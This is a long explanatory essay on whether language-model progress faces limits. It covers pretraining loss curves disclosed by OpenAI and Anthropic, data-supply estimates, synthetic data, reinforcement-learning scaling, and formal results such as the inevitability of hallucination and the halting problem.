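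OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, get this ability largely from reinforcement learning. Transformer reports that, for a time, this training brought gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that scaling up pretraining was only on hold until the easy gains in reasoning ran out.

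The strongest evidence that scaling had stopped improving models was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought xAI had relied on brute force. If he is right, Grok 4 shows that spending can't make up for weaker methods, but it doesn't show how much a larger training run would help a developer whose methods are already good.

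### OpenAI's loss measurements

Developers kept their loss figures secret, so outsiders had to base their arguments on product releases. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It includes a chart of the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted to persuade companies to agree on a loss that none of them would go below until they could understand and monitor their models better.

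OpenAI measures every model on the same text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. OpenAI keeps this code out of the training data so that the models can't memorise it. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

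| Base model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Chance given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A later model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 47% |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | 50–51% |

All of these losses are below the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.69, which applies to different text and tokens.

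The chart is nearly flat for a long stretch. The AI newsletter thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Loss fell by 0.15 in total from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. AI automation of research played a smaller part, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

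These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had run out of gains by 2024, because the loss has since fallen by another 0.15. Raschka, who argued throughout 2025 that pretraining wasn't plateauing, takes the chart as confirmation.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the loss was about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and 0.902 for o1's successor, o3. Losses this close suggest that the curve went flat because OpenAI built all three on much the same base model and put its effort into reinforcement learning. The larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, so the loss did fall when OpenAI scaled up during those years.

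### How far the curve can be trusted

thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The newsletter doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

A small test set makes the average less precise. Suppose the surprise at each token has a standard deviation of 2 and the set has 100,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the random error in the average would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. That is as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but far too small to explain a fall of 0.15. Testing every model on the same code further reduces the error in comparisons, since an unusually difficult file raises the loss for all of them. It doesn't correct for unrepresentative code, and results from a small sample of one company's code may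 not apply to other kinds of text.

A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the flat stretch. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. For example, suppose a file has 300 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total loss of 273. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 270 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 273/270, or 1.01. A model that still scored 0.91 would have improved by 10%. OpenAI's base models may therefore have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the chart suggests. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, which began long after the switch.

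The choice of test text might explain part of it. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on other text. A second loss curve, measured on ordinary writing, would help settle this.

Microsoft has provided a partial check by testing its own base model, MAI-2, on the same code, with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 got a loss of 0.819, well below the 0.90 at which OpenAI's curve had stalled. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that this is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that the two numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. He suggests that other companies should report bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the length of the text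 in bytes and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Even an accurately measured loss reflects confidence as well as correctness. Researchers at Google DeepMind have warned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Suppose a model gives the correct token a 60% chance in three cases and a 10% chance in a fourth. Its average loss is 0.96, and its first choice is right three times out of four. Another model gives the correct token a 90% chance in two cases and a 30% chance in two others, where it ranks a wrong token higher. Its average loss is lower, at 0.65, but its first choice is right only half the time.

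### Whether more compute lowered the loss

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, but Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell whether its models still follow a scaling law. The loss could fall because OpenAI used far more compute, or because it used the same amount more efficiently.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better methods mattered a great deal. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, some with far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

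That is surprisingly little compute. Nesov estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these models used less than five times as much. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, at least 25 times McCandlish's figure. Either Anthropic is well below the industry trend, or the trend has slowed since early 2025, when Epoch AI's data on closed models became sparse. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes each operation three times as effective every year, which would be a 27-fold gain over the same three years.

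The curve is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, as Pachocki concedes. To show how much this matters, the table lists the compute each improvement would take under several invented values for the irreducible loss. The calculations assume that methods stay the same and that the reducible loss falls at the rate in the original Chinchilla law.

| Assumed floor | Compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
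|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6x | 3x |
| 0.5 | 19x | 8x |
| 0.6 | 73x | 42x |
| 0.7 | 3,400x | Impossible |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponent for code may differ from Chinchilla's, but they show that the same curve is compatible with either easy progress ahead or almost none. Pachocki forecasts models between 0.68 and 0.70 by extending a recent trend and assuming that the floor is lower.

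Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. This is plausible, since the last patterns a model learns may be the hardest. But a future slowdown would then be hard to interpret, because a flattening curve could mean either that models were close to mastering the text or that developers had run out of ways to improve them. Only tests of the models' abilities would distinguish the two.

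### Gains in ability without a lower loss

Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

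Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it an inadequate basis for a limit. One reason is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its base model's loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

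| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table also helps to explain GPT-4.5's poor reception. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run evidently helped. But users were comparing GPT-4.5 with o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That model had a weaker base but had been trained to reason, and it scored five points higher than GPT-4.5.

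Epoch AI's scores show the same shift across the industry. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's more recent figures put the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a gain of just under 6 points a year. This may be the closest available estimate of progress without reasoning. The rate was 8 points a year before April 2024, so this progress may have slowed slightly. The evidence is weak, though. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain, and GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133. Developers also moved their effort to reasoning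 models, and models without reasoning would probably have improved faster if they hadn't.

Reinforcement learning and pretraining also depend on each other. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it's unclear how much further AI can improve through later training without better base models, but calls it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, AI could keep improving for some time even if pretraining stalled again.

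Pachocki gives pretraining a larger role and links the breakthroughs in mathematics to the arrival of a model with a loss of 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the breakthroughs, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

Progress sped up again in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. McCandlish said the redactions were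 commercially necessary and avoided giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Benchmark scores may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Naam thinks this is partly because benchmarks need tasks with answers that a program can mark right or wrong, while most real work is messier. Naam still describes the models' abilities as impressive, and the same data show them growing.

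### Marcus's case against scaling

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, published in March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that two of the most expensive experiments in history, at Meta and xAI, had failed. Meta had spent enormous sums on a model that was good but not great. In the same week, Musk conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around" and was rebuilding it from its foundations, after most of its founders had left. Marcus concluded that spending more on compute and data wasn't the way to artificial general intelligence. He urged researchers to turn to world models, which represent how things in the world behave, and to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

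Marcus's evidence counts against "pure scaling", the idea that money and compute alone are enough. Meta and xAI had plenty of both and still fell behind. Anthropic's disclosures also count against pure scaling, because they show that the company advanced the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

The evidence doesn't show that scaling has stopped helping. To test that, a developer would have to vary compute while keeping the methods, data and staff the same, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their 400 models. Meta and xAI differed from their rivals in all of these ways. In his remark, Musk was describing how xAI had built its company, and he didn't identify compute as the problem. If language models had reached a limit, OpenAI and Anthropic should have reached it too, but both report a lower loss and more capable models later in 2026.

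Marcus could reply that those gains came from better methods, so they don't vindicate scaling either. McCandlish's figures partly support that reply. But the better methods were still ways of training language models, and Marcus had urged researchers to work on something else.

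## Will language models run short of data or of gains from reinforcement learning?

The largest training runs will probably outgrow the supply of public human text around the end of the decade, and improving models through reinforcement learning already costs more than it did at first. Developers have ways around both of these practical bottlenecks, but the workarounds are expensive, and nobody has shown how much further progress they will allow.

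### How much text there is

Most training text comes from the web, so Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the number of pages in Google's index. Their figures, since updated to 2024, imply

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × 1 token per 4 bytes ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their median estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

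The researchers judged that developers could train on only 10 to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse, because much of it is junk. But developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. It grows by at most 10% a year, whereas the largest training datasets had been growing 2.4x a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. If those trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032.

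The datasets developers have disclosed since then are smaller than the trend implies. The trend would have reached nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026, but Microsoft AI used about 34 trillion that year, including a shorter second phase of training. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the strongest models, don't disclose their figures and may use much more.

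### How many tokens a training run needs

Training compute C is about six operations per parameter per token. If a developer uses r tokens for each parameter, the number of tokens D is therefore

D = √(rC/6).

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more text. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 in which a model that used one parameter in eight needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that used one in 32 needed six times as many. Nesov multiplies a newer estimate for dense models, 40 tokens per parameter, by these factors to get 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

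| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense, r = 20 | One in 8 active, r = 120 | One in 32 active, r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 18 trillion | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ (possible at OpenAI's Abilene site) | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ (Nesov's estimate for 2028) | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (Epoch AI's projection for 2030) | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

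A training run at Abilene could already use the entire effective stock of data if the model were sparse enough. Microsoft AI's experience supports the higher ratios of training tokens to active parameters. Its model uses about one in 28 of its parameters for each token, and the company puts the best ratio for its designs at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. It trained the model on about 860 tokens per active parameter to keep it cheap to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that raising the ratio fivefold for this reason would bring the data shortage forward by about a year.

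The original Chinchilla constants imply that developers could remove most of the reducible loss before they ran out of text. An infinitely large model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have a loss about 0.03 above the irreducible minimum, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla itself. But the remaining 0.03 may include the rarest and most difficult patterns.

### Using the same text again

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues compared models trained this way with models that saw only new text. According to Nesov, about five passes through the same text worked nearly as well as one pass through five times as much text, and further passes helped somewhat, up to about fifteen. The sparsest model in the table would need 14 passes through 100 trillion tokens in 2028, which Nesov doubts would work well.

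A commenter on Nesov's essay pointed out that these experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and that larger datasets may already repeat the same ideas in different words. Microsoft AI has some evidence that repetition does more harm at larger scale. It trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. One model's training mixture took 11.8% of its text from two science sources that contained many near-duplicates, and the other's took 0.3% from them. The first mixture did better on held-out science text in small trials and early in the full run, but the second overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft AI suspects that the duplicates caused this, but the mixtures also contained different amounts of code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

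### Text written by models

Language models can produce enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output can learn a poorer version of the original text.

Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency generates a thousand new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, a second model trained only on those documents would never encounter the fact, and neither would a third trained on the second's output. Over several generations, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, known as model collapse, in 2023.

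According to research that Villalobos and colleagues review, developers could limit the damage from training on model-written text by mixing in human text, which keeps rare material in the training data. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games. The check adds information the model didn't have about which of its answers are right.

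Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and had them write out possible continuations from puzzle positions. They then trained models on each puzzle's set of continuations followed by its known solution. The larger of these models were more likely to find the solution within 16 attempts than models trained on the solutions alone.

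By contrast, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Google's Gemma got worse on all the tasks tested outside mathematics. A smaller Qwen model got worse by less, probably because a closely related model had written the solutions. Checking the answers evidently doesn't protect a model's other abilities.

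Neither study tested whether synthetic text can replace trillions of tokens of human writing. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining and removed what it could find from its web data, yet its model competes with others of its size. Developers can therefore still train competitive models of that size without synthetic text.

Other sources of data would help less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and severely compromise privacy. The world's images and video are equivalent to perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens, which they don't consider enough to prevent a bottleneck. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

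### How much better data has contributed

Developers can also choose better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe (the design and training method) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which software filtered from much larger web scrapes.

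Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed to match the score of the 2019 version.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute efficiency gain | Gain per year |
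|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Better model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Better data and better recipes seem to overlap at this scale, at least when measured in compute. If their compute gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44x, roughly three times the joint gain. Patel and Han nonetheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

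The results may not carry over to the largest models. Microsoft AI's pretraining run used about 600,000 times as much compute as the largest run in this experiment. Careful filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has little capacity, while a large model can still learn something from mediocre text. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design are meant to make large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable on many thousands of chips. A small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57x a year is also about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 3x for algorithmic progress.

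The experiment also doesn't test what happens when text runs out, because a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. The gains came from better text and required hardly any more of it. Most of the later collections are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and Patel and Han point out that developers can refine a fixed stock of text only so far.

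The supply of human text therefore limits one method, pretraining on public writing, and more spending cannot increase how much people wrote in the past. This would become a fundamental limit on language models only if repeating text, selecting it better, using synthetic data and learning from tasks all failed to make up for the shortage.

### Why reinforcement learning may follow an S-curve

Reinforcement learning makes its own data, since a model learns from its own attempts. In a common version, the model tries each problem 16 times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

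If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain both successes and failures. That share rises to 81% at a success rate of 10% and to nearly 100% at 50%, then falls to 15% at 99%. So we should expect slow progress at first, then rapid gains, then slow progress again as the model masters the problems.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve of this shape:

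R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the success rate on held-out problems after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, B was about 2, so a model gets 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In its longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depended on the method. It rose from 52% to 61% when the last step of the model's calculations used more precise numbers, and larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A measured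 ceiling therefore applies only to the model, recipe and set of problems tested. Some flattening is also inevitable because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Two developers reported in 2026 that they hadn't reached a plateau. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the success rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, and Microsoft AI saw the same pattern over thousands of steps. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so these results don't rule one out. Cheng and colleagues found that both shapes fitted the first 200 steps of two training runs almost perfectly. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted.

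### What reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord argued that the gains available from reinforcement learning for little compute were nearly exhausted. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, letting a model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Earlier estimates had equated a hundredfold increase in pretraining with a thousandfold increase in reasoning. Together with Ord's comparison, they imply that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

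Ord attributes the poor rate partly to how little information reinforcement learning provides. A model may write thousands of tokens and then be trained only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

OpenAI could do this at first because it was using so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use the same amount, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that reinforcement learning compute would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, and Ord estimates that it improves performance about as much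 as letting the model reason three times as long.

Ord is probably right that reinforcement learning no longer offers large gains for little additional compute, but the millionfold figure is very uncertain. It combines several rough ratios, relies mostly on one company's charts of one contest, AIME, and assumes that methods stay the same, although Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods. AIME is also nearly useless for measuring progress now, since Microsoft AI's model scores 97% on the 2025 edition.

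Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss later fell again, in 2026. Progress in pretraining matters here because reinforcement learning works better on a better base model. Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better final result, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For their smallest model, the best share of compute to use on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If these results hold for large models, a shortage of text would also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning.

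### Whether it creates abilities or draws them out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, then pretraining limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 2025 using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

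| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| Average score with 400 attempts | 99% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A, but it lost its rare successes on B.

Several studies from 2026 support this view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they had started from. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to its score on any test set. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all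 of them when given up to 64 attempts.

The evidence has weaknesses. Yang gave each model only eight attempts per problem, and the starting models had already learned to reason, many of them from a stronger model's outputs. Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model may eventually guess the right answer when few answers are possible. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

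Other results suggest the opposite. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics and found that the share of BoxNet planning puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But the same measure fell in most of their mathematics tests. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both one and 32 attempts from applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model.

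Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a sense the base model can already produce every solution. But if a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts to produce the whole proof. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model produces the whole proof in 37% of attempts. Cheng and colleagues would call this reweighting, since their theory explains wider coverage without any new strategies, but anyone using the model would see a new ability.

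The practical obstacle is getting the model to solve a hard problem for the first time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give the model no reward to learn from. A developer can start with easier problems and work up, or show the model solutions from a stronger model. Both methods require a good supply of problems at the right difficulty, with answers that a program can check.

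This makes reinforcement learning a practical bottleneck too. The measured ceilings on its gains have moved whenever researchers changed the training recipe or used a better base model, and no one has identified a ceiling that applies to every recipe. The gains will be hardest to extend to work that takes months to evaluate or has no agreed right answer, because developers can't easily tell which attempts to reward.

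## Has anyone proved a fundamental limit on language models?

Researchers have proved several limits on language models, but they have not proved that scaling must stop at any particular level of capability. Most of the limits apply to every computer and, as far as anyone knows, to people as well. One applies only to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

### Why every model must get something wrong

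A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every model hallucinates on at least one possible task. They treat a model as a program that turns each input text into an output text in finite time, and a task as a rule that gives one correct output for each input. By their definition, a model hallucinates on a task if its output ever differs from the correct one.

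The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof lists all the models and all the questions, then defines a rule that makes model 1 wrong on question 1, model 2 wrong on question 2, and so on. Here is an example with three models and yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
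| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer under the rule | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once, because the rule makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answer given by the model with the same number. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer differ from the answers of that model and all the models before it in the list. Model 100 is then wrong on question 100 and every later question. They count each stage of a model's training as a separate model, so more training doesn't prevent these errors.

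*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents the same theorem as one of several limits on scaling. Because of a slip, its proof of the infinite version guarantees only one error for each model, but the original proof is sound.

The proof works for any list of programs, including calculators and search engines, so it isn't specific to language models. It also covers people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The question "Will you answer no to this question?" is a small version of the proof, because yes and no are both wrong answers.

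Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination must also be inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. This step is the weak point, because they build the rule from the models' own answers, while facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what any model answers. The theorem shows that no model is right under every possible rule, but users only need a model that is right about this world, on the questions they ask.

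Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. If the list starts with the shortest programs, a model's position in it, written in binary, is about as long as the model's program, and so is the first question the model is certain to get wrong. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, that is two terabytes of text. A different ordering could make that question shorter, but it would also change the rule. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue on similar grounds that the theorem can't explain the hallucinations people see in practice.

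Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover a model that gets information from elsewhere, such as a database or a calculator, and that a model can avoid being wrong by declining to answer. But developers often discourage models from declining. Mohsin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. If wrong answers scored −1, the same guess would average −0.8. Some hallucination therefore comes from the way developers grade models, which they can change.

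### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H to predict whether D itself will stop, and then does the opposite, so H's prediction about D would be wrong.

Mohsin and colleagues add that a language model asked whether programs halt must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a programmer could attach a list of corrections, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

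They consider this relevant in practice because users ask models whether a loop in their code will end. But Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. Programmers can usually tell whether the loops they write will end, and so can a language model. When a loop is too hard, both can answer that they don't know. Nobody has shown that people are exempt from Turing's theorem.

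Xu and colleagues also list problems that computers can solve, but only slowly. One is writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so for n = 100 a machine that wrote a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Other problems on the list, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, are known to be hard only if P differs from NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Neither scaling language models nor replacing them with another kind of program would make such problems fast to solve.

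### Limited memory

A model's parameters limit how much it can memorise. If the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions follow no pattern, each answer takes one bit to store, so a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can memorise at most 16 trillion of them. The same reasoning applies to a hard disk or a brain.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that learning such facts would also take more examples than any dataset could supply. To learn m facts with an error rate of ε and a failure probability of δ, they say a model needs at least

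(m/ε²) × ln(m/δ)

examples, ignoring a constant factor. For a million facts, an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, that is about 170 billion examples. But their proof takes a number of examples that would be enough and presents it as the number required. If every example states one fact correctly and all the facts are equally common, a model will see each of them at least once, with 95% probability, after m × ln(m/δ) examples, or about 17 million.

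Some facts are rarer than others, and the rarest may not appear in the training text at all. That is a good reason to let a model look up an obscure person's date of birth instead of memorising it.

The other limits that Mohsin and colleagues describe come from the way present methods handle long documents, reasoning, retrieved text and images. The researchers suggest remedies for several of these limits, including new forms of attention (the mechanism a model uses to look back at earlier tokens).

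### What a model can work out in a single pass

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer text gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same.

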